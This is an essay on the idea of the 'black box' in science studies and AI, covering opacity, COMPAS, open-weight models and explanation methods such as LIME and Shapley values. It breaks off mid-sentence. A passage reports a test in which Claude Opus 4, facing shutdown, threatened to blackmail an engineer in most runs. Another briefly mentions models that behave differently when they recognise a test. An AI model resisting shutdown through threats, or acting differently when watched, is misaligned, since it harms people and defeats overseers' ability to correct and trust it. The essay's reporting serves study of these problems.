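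In 1980, the computer is still a project nicknamed Eagle, which Tom West's team is trying to build at Data General in Westborough, Massachusetts. The company has moved its research to North Carolina, and West has to pretend that he is not working on a new computer. He decides that Eagle must run customers' old software, so some of his best engineers leave because they wanted to design something neater. He also chooses new chips that the manufacturer may not be able to deliver. At first the prototype runs for only a few seconds at a time. Software, manufacturing and marketing staff all want to try it, and each group's tests expose new faults. Once the team has fixed enough of them, a maintenance crew wheels the machine away. Five years later, it runs in the background in Whittaker's office, where it is treated like any other piece of furniture.

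Latour starts from the cyberneticians' black box, about which a person needs to know only the input and output, but he argues that the box stays shut because what is inside it works. Whittaker ignores the history of the double helix because the helix works in his programs. If the Eagle computer had kept crashing, he would have heard a lot about chips and deadlines. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour made this a general rule: "the more science and technology succeed, the more opaque and obscure they become".

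If Whittaker took the case off his computer, he would find boards and chips, but no sign that West had hidden the project from his own company or that good engineers had quit over the design. For Latour, opening the box means going back to a time and place where people are still arguing. The same applies to a sentence in a textbook, such as the statement that DNA is a double helix. A historian can restore who said it and who doubted it, and then the laboratory, the rivals and the equipment.

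One of his own scenes complicates this. A friend lets West into a building at night, where he pulls the circuit boards out of a VAX, the rival computer made by DEC. He is relieved to see how complicated and expensive it is. He also thinks he can see DEC's cautious, bureaucratic organisation in the way the parts communicate, though he says the theory is useful whether or not it is true. Taking a machine apart can therefore teach someone about its makers. But West was choosing between the same kinds of design that month, so he knew what DEC could have done instead. A visitor without that knowledge would not have seen the organisation in the boards.

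In the more contested part of his account, which concerns truth, Latour contrasts two explanations of why people accepted the helix. The usual one is that they accepted it because it was right, and the other is that it became more right each time someone else accepted it. The second makes better sense as a claim about which arguments people could use at the time than as a literal claim, which would be absurd because accepting the model did not change the shape of DNA. Watson and Crick could not consult later chemistry, and neither could Priestley and Lavoisier. Latour therefore forbids historians to explain the end of a dispute by citing nature.

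That is good advice for describing 1953 without hindsight, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the box has stayed shut. Pauling's reputation could not save a structure that would have flown apart. Some researchers did reopen the question in the 1970s, when groups in New Zealand and India proposed a "warped zipper" with two strands lying side by side. Within a few years there was new evidence against it, including much more detailed pictures of DNA crystals.

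### How the bicycle became obvious

In science studies, interpretive flexibility means that competent people can read the same finding or object in different ways. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, took the idea from studies of scientific disputes. In 1975, for example, the physicist Henry Hill reported that the Sun was oscillating at several frequencies. By 1978 six groups had looked for the oscillations without finding them, and physicists had to decide whether Hill had discovered something or made a mistake. Pinch and Bijker proposed to study machines similarly, by asking what an object meant to different groups before one version prevailed.

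Their main example was the high-wheeled bicycle, or penny-farthing. Its pedals were fixed to the front wheel, so each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference, about 4.7 metres for a wheel 1.5 metres across. A smaller wheel would have been slower, but the large wheel seated the rider high up, so there was farther to fall.

Young men of means "and nerve" rode the high-wheeler for sport, and the danger was part of the appeal. Women were expected to ride tricycles. A woman on a high-wheeler risked a fall, had to manage her skirt, and faced disapproval if she wore trousers instead. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* treats the bicycle as two machines, an "Unsafe machine" for women and a "Macho machine" for young men. It also counts people who opposed cycling as one of the groups that mattered.

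Each group had its own problems, and designers offered several solutions to each, including lower wheels and high-wheelers modified for safety. Some possible solutions were not technical, such as a change in attitudes toward women wearing trousers. Lawson's Bicyclette, an early model, had a chain driving the rear wheel. The chain let a small wheel turn several times for each turn of the pedals, so a rider could go fast without sitting high.

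Groups can reach closure without solving the original problem. Persuasion can be enough. One manufacturer advertised a lower bicycle as almost absolutely safe, and buyers who believed this no longer saw a safety problem. A group can also adopt a solution because it solves a different problem. John Boyd Dunlop's air tyre, patented in 1888, was meant to reduce vibration, which did not bother sporting cyclists. They laughed when it appeared on the racetrack, but adopted it for its speed after it beat the other tyres.

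Pinch and Bijker date the invention of the safety bicycle to the period from 1879 to 1898, although a historian could have picked 1884. At the start of that period, people saw a jumble of two- and three-wheelers. By the end, "safety bicycle" meant low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres, and nobody had to list these features. Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* names women, elderly men and racing cyclists as the groups that Pinch and Bijker thought crucial to the outcome. The black box partly reopened in the 1970s, when riders in northern California rebuilt heavy old bicycles to race down mountain tracks and manufacturers again had frames and tyres to argue about.

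If an engineer said that the chain-driven bicycle won because it was better, Pinch and Bijker would ask for whom. That objection is strong for the early years, when some riders wanted a dangerous machine, but weaker for the air tyre. Racing cyclists already agreed on what they wanted from a bicycle, so they argued only briefly once the tyre met that standard.

### Missile guidance

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a black box that was an actual sealed unit, and one that people never fully stopped arguing about. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he interviewed the engineers who built inertial guidance systems for nuclear missiles. These systems steer without any outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam them. Instruments measure the missile's acceleration, gyroscopes track its direction, and a computer uses these measurements to calculate its speed and position.

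Some physicists had doubted that such a box could work, because an accelerometer cannot distinguish acceleration from gravity. In 1953 Charles Stark Draper's group at MIT largely settled that dispute by flying an aircraft from Massachusetts to Los Angeles with an inertial system guiding it. Accuracy was a harder problem, because on an intercontinental flight an error of one metre per second when the engines stop can move the point of impact by several kilometres. The United States tested its missiles by firing them west from California across the Pacific. In a war it would have fired them north over the Arctic, where gravity varies differently along the route, and nobody could test their accuracy on that path.

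Critics, including advocates of crewed bombers, used this gap to attack the official numbers. MacKenzie found a pattern in who believed the numbers, which he called the certainty trough. The engineers who produced them had doubts because they knew how the numbers had been made, and opponents of the missiles had more doubts. The most confident were people committed to the missiles who used the numbers but had not produced them. Black-boxing in his account is therefore uneven, and the people who produce the numbers may be less inclined to treat the box as closed than the committed people who use them.

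### Winner's objections

The political theorist Langdon Winner thought that these studies stopped too early, and wrote that the box the sociologists had opened was "a remarkably hollow one". According to AcaWiki's *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, which summarises his 1993 article, he praised them for their empirical rigour and for questioning the line between the social and the technical. But he complained that they explained how a technology came about and said almost nothing about how it affected people afterwards. He thought that by following "relevant" groups, they overlooked people who were affected by a technology but had no part in shaping it. He also thought that attention to the parties in a dispute hid deeper economic and cultural causes, and that by declining to judge, the sociologists in effect accepted things as they were.

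The complaint about missing groups applies to Pinch and Bijker. They treat women as a separate group in the history of the bicycle because this helps to explain the design, but they would not expect to do so for fluorescent lamps. This rule is reasonable for explaining why a lamp looks as it does. But it would leave out a woman whose factory could put her on night shifts because of the lamps, since she had no influence on their design. Women cyclists appear in the story partly because manufacturers hoped to sell to them.

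Steve Woolgar had already criticized Winner's method. Winner's most famous example was a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, which he said the planner Robert Moses had built to keep out buses and therefore poor and black New Yorkers. Woolgar objected that Winner's political reading of the bridges was one interpretation among others, so Winner could not treat it as a settled basis for judgment. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out that buses were banned from the parkways anyway, so the height of the bridges could have made little difference. This weakens the example, but not Winner's claim that the effects of technologies deserve study.

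Other constructivists conceded more. In a 1995 book on bicycles, plastics and light bulbs, Wiebe Bijker gave power a larger role in the theory and argued that showing how a technology could have turned out differently is politically useful, because it weakens the claim that nobody had a choice. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later article, borrows concepts from political economy and the sociology of organisations to bring in the social structures that the early studies neglected, and calls the existing work on them limited. These additions answer Winner's complaint about deeper causes better than his complaint about moral judgement, because showing that people had a choice does not show that they chose badly.

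### Boxes that researchers may want to leave shut

Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) describes a black box that scientists do better to leave closed, whereas Whitley, Latour and Woolgar all wrote as though someone ought to open the boxes. Her example, as Paßmann and Boersma retell it, is a heart surgeon who wants to be present when colleagues remove a donor's heart, to see and feel the organ before transplanting it. Nobody can say exactly what the surgeon learns, yet everyone involved thinks the visit necessary. Knorr Cetina called the scientist's body a black-boxed instrument that works best as a silent part of the equipment. Paßmann and Boersma compare this to typing a PIN, which people can do until they start to think about the digits.

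Whittaker's computer is a black box because the disputes over it have been forgotten, whereas the surgeon's sense of touch is one because the surgeon cannot put the skill into words, and trying to may disturb it. Her example supports leaving the surgeon alone during an operation, but it is not a reason for an observer to avoid studying what the surgeon does. It also does not show whether the visit helps patients, because it relies on surgeons' agreement that they need the visit, not on a comparison of transplants with and without it.

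Paßmann and Boersma apply the idea to software. Two researchers mapped Twitter data with a program called Gephi. They were willing to stand by the result when two points lay 20 centimetres apart, but would not say anything about a gap of 2 centimetres. They did not need to understand every step of the program to know when to distrust it. But they could acquire that skill only by using the program often enough, and perhaps by checking it against other evidence, so it does not help someone who sees a single map.

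### Is a pocket calculator a black box?

A shopper adds up a column of prices by hand and gets £43.10, then gets £42.10 on a calculator. If she responds by checking her own sum, that is a fair sign that the calculator is a black box for her in the settlement sense, meaning she has stopped asking whether to believe it. Not knowing how a machine works makes it a black box only in the input-output sense. She might know nothing about how a strange machine from a market stall works and still distrust it completely.

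People who use a calculator also do some of its work without noticing. On a simple eight-digit calculator, 1 ÷ 3 × 3 gives 0.9999999, because the machine cuts off the endless row of 3s before it multiplies. Most people read this as 1 and carry on. A child who has just learned about fractions may ask why the answer is wrong, which briefly reopens the black box by raising the question of how the calculator works.

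Few people who use a spreadsheet know that the arithmetic inside it was disputed for years before it became a black box. In the late 1970s a committee began to write a common standard for how computers should store and round numbers. On many machines very tiny results became zero, so a program could subtract one number from a different number and get zero. The mathematician William Kahan and his allies wanted tiny results to lose their digits gradually, which would prevent this. DEC, the maker of the VAX, objected that the rule would be slow and costly. Kahan's side won, and the standard appeared in 1985.

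Teachers argued separately about whether children should use calculators at all. Schools have set different rules for different ages and examinations, and some are still debating the question.

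## Secrecy, missing expertise and complexity

The shopper's calculator is a black box because she has stopped asking how it works, whereas people who call an AI model a black box usually want to know how it works and cannot find out. Suppose a bank's model rejects a customer's loan application. The bank may refuse to tell her how the model works. If it showed her the code, she might not be able to read it. If she hired a programmer who could, he might still be unable to say why the model rejected her.

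### Burrell's three forms of opacity

Jenna Burrell separated these obstacles in a 2016 article that scholars of algorithms still cite as a starting point. The first is that companies and governments hide how their systems work. They sometimes have good reasons, since a spam filter stops working once spammers can read its rules, but Burrell added that secrecy can also help a company dodge regulation or hide discrimination. The second is a lack of technical training, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between how a model computes and how people reason, which prevents even experts from understanding the model.

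Burrell illustrated the mismatch with a simple spam filter that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. If "our" counts 0.5, "click" 0.4 and "please" 0.3, and the filter blocks any message that scores more than 1, it will block "Please click to see our prices", which scores 1.2. A person recognises spam by its genre, such as the letter from a stranger who needs help moving a fortune out of the country. The filter ignores word order and relies on ordinary words. Someone who reads all the weights can check the sum but does not learn why "our" is suspicious. Burrell found something similar in a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two loops, but the network's units did not correspond to loops or strokes.

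The distinction between these obstacles matters because they have different remedies. Disclosure or an outside audit can address concealment, and education can address a lack of training. None of these helps much with the mismatch between machine-learning methods and human reasoning. Burrell suggested responding to that mismatch by using simpler models, checking the results for discrimination, or keeping machine learning out of some decisions.

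The legal scholar Frank Pasquale concentrated on concealment in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about credit scoring, search engines and finance. He distinguished real secrecy, such as a lock or a password, from legal secrecy, which obliges people to keep certain information confidential. When secrecy fails, a company can turn to obfuscation, for example by answering an investigator's request with 30 million pages of documents. Pasquale called the result of all three tactics "opacity", which he defined as "remediable incomprehensibility". He assumed that somebody could explain the system if the law required it, which was fair for most of the credit scores and financial products he wrote about but does not hold for a large neural network.

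Frank Pasquale did not think publishing everything was the answer, even where the problem was secrecy. Companies that have to disclose their methods may respond by making them more complicated, which can be just as effective at keeping outsiders from understanding them. He preferred what he called qualified transparency, in which regulators or trusted auditors see what the public does not.

### Opaque to whom, and when

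The Digressions & Impressions post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself, and treats the mismatch she describes as a variant of an older idea from the philosophy of science. Paul Humphreys developed that idea to describe computer simulations. His 2009 paper, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process "epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" if and only if X does not know at t "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process".

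The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time. Humphreys's example for the person is a step in a mathematical proof, which one reader may need to see before she accepts the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to count. The time matters because scientists use simulations for many equations that nobody can solve exactly, and the computer works towards an answer through an enormous number of small calculations. Humphreys argued that if mathematicians later found an exact solution, the opacity would disappear, although the equations would be the same. On this definition, "the model is a black box" is incomplete unless the speaker says for whom and when. For example, the bank may already know things that the refused customer could later learn by suing it.

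Humphreys also defined a stronger condition. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thought that most computational science was essentially opaque to human beings, because no person or group could follow so many calculations at such speed. He dated the start of this opacity to the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an answer from a large number of random trials, on electronic computers. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) points out that physicists used such simulations even when they could not follow them. The essay adds a condition to Humphreys's idea, that the person responsible for a decision must be able to survey the steps in time to make it. A later post on the same blog, *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering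 and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), applies that test and concludes that large language models are opaque to their engineers as well as their users.

Whether a program is essentially opaque depends partly on which of its elements count as relevant. A payroll program that works out a million people's wages performs more calculations than anyone could check by hand. If every calculation is relevant, the program is essentially opaque to every accountant. If an accountant needs only the rule (hours times rate, minus tax), it is not opaque to her. The number of calculations alone therefore doesn't explain why a neural network is hard to understand. The payroll program has a short rule that covers all its calculations, and nobody has such a rule for a large language model.

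The definition is also all or nothing, since one unknown element makes a process opaque. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. This fits ordinary speech better, since we would say a model is less opaque to an engineer who knows what most of its parts do than to one who knows nothing about it.

Others doubt that opacity is relative to a person. According to Facchini and Termine, most researchers who build explanation methods implicitly treat it as a property of the machine that results from its inner complexity. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, likewise argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the people who face it. The two views are closer than they sound, because opacity can depend on both the machine's complexity and the person's abilities. But a researcher who looks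 only at the machine will overlook cases in which teaching someone to read the code would be enough.

### How a network learns and what it has learned

The philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2022 that neural networks are opaque in two ways. People may not know how training gets a network to perform well, and they may not know which features of the data it has learned to rely on. He considered these independent because researchers can investigate either one while ignoring the other.

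Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby's 2017 study deals only with how networks learn. They tracked how much information each layer held about the input and about the right answer during training. They reported two phases, in which the layers first gained information about the answer and then lost unneeded information about the input. Others later found that this result depends on the type of unit in the network. For Boge's purpose, it matters only that the inputs were arbitrary patterns of dots, so nobody could learn about a real subject from the study.

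In 2018, Spencer Chang and two fellow physicists trained networks to pick out simulated collisions that had produced a hypothetical new particle. To find out whether a network was using the particle's mass, they removed that information by reweighting the data so that every mass was equally common. If collisions at one mass were three times as common as at another, each of the more common ones counted a third as much. Then they checked how much worse the network did.

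The physicists tried this with two versions of the particle. For one, removing the mass left the network unable to do the task. For the other, the network still did better than chance until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew out. They could therefore say what the network had learned without knowing how it had learned it.

They knew the right answer because they had written the simulation. Boge was more worried about genuine discoveries. Climate modellers write their ideas about the atmosphere into a simulation, whereas the makers of a neural network start with data and rely on training to find the useful patterns. If such a network picked out some odd collisions in real data, physicists might have a discovery without being able to say what was odd about them. Boge thought that only neural networks had this problem, which is doubtful, since other learning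 methods also find patterns that nobody programmed in, but the problem can be serious even if other methods share it.

In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim uses Boge's distinction to argue that many explanation methods make a model's computation more visible but leave what the model has learned largely unresolved.

### Three cases

COMPAS is a program that courts and parole boards in several American states use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), calculates the scores from a questionnaire and the person's criminal record. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read, wrote in 2019 that COMPAS is secret but not complicated. The company's guide supports her, at least for the violent-crime score, which it describes as a weighted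 sum of the person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and record of breaking rules such as bail conditions. The score could be calculated by hand with the weights, but the guide leaves them out.

Secrecy alone can do a lot of harm. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with an excellent record, was refused parole after COMPAS rated him a high risk. He found that an officer had answered one question about him wrongly, but he could not prove that the mistake mattered because he did not know how much the question counted. He compared other prisoners' answers and scores with his own and concluded that it counted a great deal. He was using Ashby's method, but only on the few cases he could find. Northpointe could easily have told him how much the question counted.

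Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is nearly the opposite case. Anyone has been able to download its weights since 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on the day of its release the model matched a leading commercial model released 64 days earlier, and it was still the best open-weight model a month later.

According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes. Even a compressed version needs about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can run. A person reading one weight a second without stopping would need almost 89,000 years to finish. Even after seeing every weight, she would know no more about why the model answers as it does than Burrell's reader knew about the word "our".

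The release lets a laboratory with enough computers run Kimi itself, record any activation and change it to see what happens, whereas a researcher who rents a model over the internet gets little more than its text. But Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code, and he puts the Kimi models in the open-weight group. The laboratory therefore still lacks the training data, which anyone who wants to know what the model has learned would like to see first.

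Humphreys's definition distinguishes between the people involved better than the word "open" does. Nearly everything about the model is out of reach for someone with only a laptop. The laboratory knows the weights but not the data. Moonshot knows both but still has no short rule for what the model does.

In the last case, outsiders get access to information that is not published. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it does not publish everything because some information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. The arrangement is close to Pasquale's qualified transparency. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six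 METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. They therefore know less about Claude's architecture than a stranger who downloads Kimi can know about Kimi's, because nobody can run a model without the plan of its layers. But they may learn things about a company's tests and safeguards that no download contains. Someone would need the company's records to find out whether Anthropic ignored a warning, but would need the network's architecture to trace an answer through it.

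Anthropic described its aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. If it succeeded completely, METR would be as well informed as Anthropic, which would deal with secrecy, but METR would still face the same complexity as Anthropic's own researchers.

### Krishnan's case against the "black box problem"

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the "black box problem" is ill-defined and that people would do better to discuss the other problems that concern them.

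Krishnan first argues that "interpretable", "explicable" and "opaque" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. A defender of these terms could offer Humphreys's definition of opacity, which is precise except for the word "relevant". That exception supports her argument, because nobody can say what is relevant without first saying what they want to know. However, doctors treated pain for centuries without an exact definition of it, so a word can be useful even when it is vague.

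Krishnan next argues that, without an adequate account of interpretability, nobody can tell whether a technical feature supplies it. One researcher might count a model as interpretable because it has few weights, or because its rules fit on one page. Another could choose a different feature, and the two would have no way to settle the disagreement. This is her strongest point against papers that simply announce that a model is interpretable. It has less force against a researcher who names a task, such as predicting what the model will do if an applicant's income rises, and tests whether people can perform it using the explanation. But that researcher has already taken Krishnan's advice by replacing a general word with a particular aim.

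Krishnan then argues that in many cases interpretability is a means to a further end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that people can often reach that end in other ways. She concludes that people who speak of a black box problem mistake one possible solution for the problem itself, and that this discourages the search for other solutions.

The COMPAS case supports her point about discrimination. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand people in Florida with whether they were charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among those who were not, the program had rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The journalists found this without seeing the formula. Northpointe replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

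A made-up example shows how both could be right. Fifty of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, as will 20 of the 100 in group B. A score labels some of the 200 people high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of those labelled, how many reoffend | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| People who will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
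| Of those, how many get the label anyway | 20 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

The score passes Northpointe's test because a high-risk label means the same thing in both groups. It fails ProPublica's because people in group A who do not reoffend are four times as likely to get that label as those in group B. Mathematicians and computer scientists soon proved that, when groups reoffend at different rates, no score can pass both tests unless it predicts perfectly. Publishing the five weights would not have shown which test a court should care about.

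Rodríguez is a harder case for Krishnan. He wanted to show that one decision about him rested on a mistake. Statistics about thousands of other people could not show that, so he needed the formula. But Krishnan could reply that the formula only had to be disclosed, and that nobody would have had to invent a method for interpreting COMPAS.

Krishnan's argument works least well where understanding is itself the goal. A physicist who uses a network to look for new particles wants to know what it found, and accurate predictions are no substitute. Safety researchers face a similar difficulty with models that can recognise a test, since these models may behave differently when tested and looking inside may be the best option left. Krishnan could still say that "finding out whether this model behaves differently in tests" is a better name for that problem than "the black box", because researchers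 could at least tell when they had solved it.

### Who answers for a machine nobody understands

The phrase "black box" can also serve as an excuse. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) collects remarks in which computer scientists described neural networks in terms of magic and alchemy. One leading researcher, Stuart Russell, said that their success was largely "still a kind of magic". At the same time, companies and researchers promote these systems as extremely accurate. Campolo and Crawford argue that this combination protects the makers, because accuracy gives a system authority over people while mystery lets its makers say they could not have foreseen the harm it does.

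One of their examples is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who reported that software could infer sexual orientation from a photograph. Given a picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, the software correctly identified which was gay 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. For women, the figures were 71% and 54%. Wang and Kosinski suggested that faces contain more information about orientation than the human brain can interpret, and thought the result was consistent with a theory about prenatal hormones.

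Campolo and Crawford answer by listing the decisions people made along the way. The pictures came from a dating website, and paid workers removed everyone who was not white. The researchers allowed for two genders and two orientations, and turned each face into 4,096 numbers before a simple statistical model classified it. All of this was known, but the researchers did not know which differences between the pictures the program had used. In Boge's terms, they did not know what the system had learned. Later critics pointed to glasses, make-up, beards and the angle of the camera. The researchers should have investigated such differences before suggesting hormones as an explanation.

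Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, makes the complaint about the companies that sell language models. His example is a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at an invented company. Emails revealed that an engineer planned to shut the model down and hinted that he was having an affair. In 84% of runs the model threatened to blackmail him, and news reports presented this as a glimpse into a black box. Salvaggio objects that the testers had written a story that left the model only two options, and that the model continued the story.

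Salvaggio also insists that interpretability is not the same as transparency. A company decides what instructions to give its model before each conversation, what data to train it on and what standards to use in choosing that data, so it knows all of these things. When outsiders do not know them, he writes, "That's not a black box. It's just a policy decision." His example is Grok, which Elon Musk had promised would seek the truth about the universe. According to Salvaggio, much of Grok's distinctive character came from a line of plain English in its hidden instructions.

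Interpretability researchers reply that models would remain partly unexplained even if companies disclosed everything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He has a commercial interest in making AI seem impressive, so his word alone is weak evidence, but Salvaggio accepts the statement as accurate and adds that companies cannot precisely edit what their models have learned. Companies would make more money if they could. Open-weight models provide better evidence, because university researchers with no product to sell can download and study them. If companies were only pretending not to understand their models, these researchers should have been able to expose them. They have explained parts of some models, but nobody has fully explained a large one.

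Salvaggio is also too quick to say that we know how such models work. Knowing that they continue a text in ways that resemble their training data does not explain why the model chose blackmail in 84% of runs instead of 20%, or what was different about the other runs. An engineer who wants to lower the figure needs that kind of explanation.

The makers' ignorance is real, but it is a poor excuse because they can meet some of their responsibilities without understanding how a model works. Chemists did not find out how aspirin relieves pain until 1971, more than 70 years after it went on sale, so Amodei was exaggerating when he called the lack of understanding in AI essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. A company that sold contaminated aspirin in 1950 could not have defended itself by saying that nobody knew how the drug worked, because it knew how to keep a factory clean and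 could have tested the tablets. A company that releases a model can likewise test it, limit its uses, and withdraw it if complaints come in.

The excuse is stronger when the harm depended on something no reasonable test would have found. Even then, it shows only that the company was not careless, and the company may still have to pay damages, as is often the case when a product has a hidden defect.

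Humphreys's definition suggests that anyone who claims that nobody knew should say who did not know, when, and which fact about the system they were missing. The company's test results and internal warnings would usually answer that, but the company decides who sees them. It can therefore be truthful about the complexity of its model and still use secrecy to stop anyone from checking what it knew.

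## How interpretability researchers study a model's inside

Researchers who have a model's weights already have access to its inside, so for them, opening the black box has to mean something else. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes interpretation as translating what a model has learned into a language people can understand. Because a translation can be wrong, researchers usually check it by changing something in the input or the network and seeing whether the model responds as their description predicts.

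Post-hoc explanations describe how a model's answers depend on its inputs, while mechanistic interpretability describes the steps the model takes to get from input to answer. Critics such as Cynthia Rudin would rather not use models that need such explanations for important decisions.

### Explaining one answer from outside

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, and explains one answer at a time. Suppose a model has classified a message as coming from a discussion group about atheism rather than one about Christianity. LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with random words missing and runs the model on each. Then it looks for a short weighted sum of words that gives roughly the same answers, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. If the probability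 of "atheism" falls by about 0.3 whenever "Posting" is missing and stays the same when "God" is missing, "Posting" gets a weight of about 0.3 and "God" a weight of about 0. The user sees only the few words with the largest weights.

This sum is a surrogate model that only has to imitate the program for messages similar to a given one, just as a straight line can approximate a short stretch of a winding road.

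Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on new messages. The explanations, which LIME produced without using the program's weights, showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The program would probably have failed on messages from other sources, and nobody could have guessed this from its accuracy.

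LIME can explain a model only in terms its user has chosen. For pictures, it usually greys out patches and records how the model's output changes. If a model labels a photograph old-fashioned because of its sepia tone, a list of patches can't show that.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, which is a starting value plus one number for each feature of the input. To choose the numbers, they turned to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who had worked out in 1953 how to share a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally. The calculation starts from the model's prediction when it knows nothing about the case, reveals the features one at a time, and notes how much the prediction changes at each step. The size of a change can depend on the order, so the calculation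 covers every possible order and takes the average. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out feature i. The model's prediction given only the features in S is f(S), n is the total number of features, and |S| is the number in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

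The features' shares always add up to the difference between the starting value and the final prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of assigning shares does this while also giving missing features nothing and never reducing a feature's share when its contribution grows.

Two made-up lending models show what the shares leave out. Both score an applicant on whether she has a steady job and whether she owns a home. The adding model gives 5 points for each, while the both-or-nothing model gives 10 points to an applicant who has both and 0 to anyone else. To keep the sums simple, this example counts an unknown feature as absent, whereas real programs usually average over other people's values.

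| What the model knows about her | Adding model | Both-or-nothing model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| She has a steady job | 5 | 0 |
| She owns a home | 5 | 0 |
| She has a job and a home | 10 | 10 |

In the adding model, the job adds 5 points whether it comes first or second, and so does the home. In the both-or-nothing model, the job adds 0 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, which averages to 5, and the same goes for the home. An applicant with both therefore gets the same explanation from either lender, 5 points for the job and 5 for the home. But if she sold her home, she would lose 5 points under the adding model and all 10 under the both-or-nothing model.

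Unlike the two logic circuits with different wiring, these lending models are easy to tell apart from outside by having each one score a person with a job and no home. So the Shapley values contain less information than the inputs and outputs used to calculate them.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proved that a single set of Shapley values is generally not enough to tell whether a model adds its features up or combines them, because the formula splits every joint effect evenly among the features involved. A feature can get a share of zero while taking part in several joint effects that cancel out. Bordt and von Luxburg propose listing joint effects separately. The adding model then gets 5 for each feature and 0 for the pair, and the both-or-nothing model gets 0 for each feature and 10 for the pair. But ten features can form 1,013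 groups of two or more, so a complete explanation can become as hard to read as the model.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar example with numbers in place of yes-or-no features. The model calculates x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃, and each input is 0 on average. When all three inputs are 1, each gets a share of 1, although changing x₂ or x₃ would move the prediction twice as much as changing x₁. These equal shares would mislead a reader who wants to know what to change, which is why *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the method conceptually limited for models that do more than add up their inputs.

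Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, list further faults. Programs usually estimate Shapley values from random samples, because there are too many combinations of features to try, so two runs on the same loan application can name different features as the most important. Several explanations can also be true at once, which lets a lender choose among them. It could tell a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income and leave out that she would also have got it if she were a man.

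### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to post-hoc explanation in general. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, who has no way of knowing it.

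An explanation can also predict a model's answers while describing a calculation the model never makes. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the American data that Rudin used, so a rule based on race might imitate the model fairly well. A defendant might then read that the model expects her arrest because she is black. Rudin thinks ProPublica's journalists made this kind of mistake when they fitted a simple formula that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. This objection does not apply to their comparison of error rates, which did not use that formula.

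Rudin would rather start with a model that needs no explanation. One program, CORELS, searches for the list of rules with the best balance between accuracy and length. If its user sets the price of a rule at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when the rule removes at least one error in every hundred cases. Using data from Broward County in Florida, it produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

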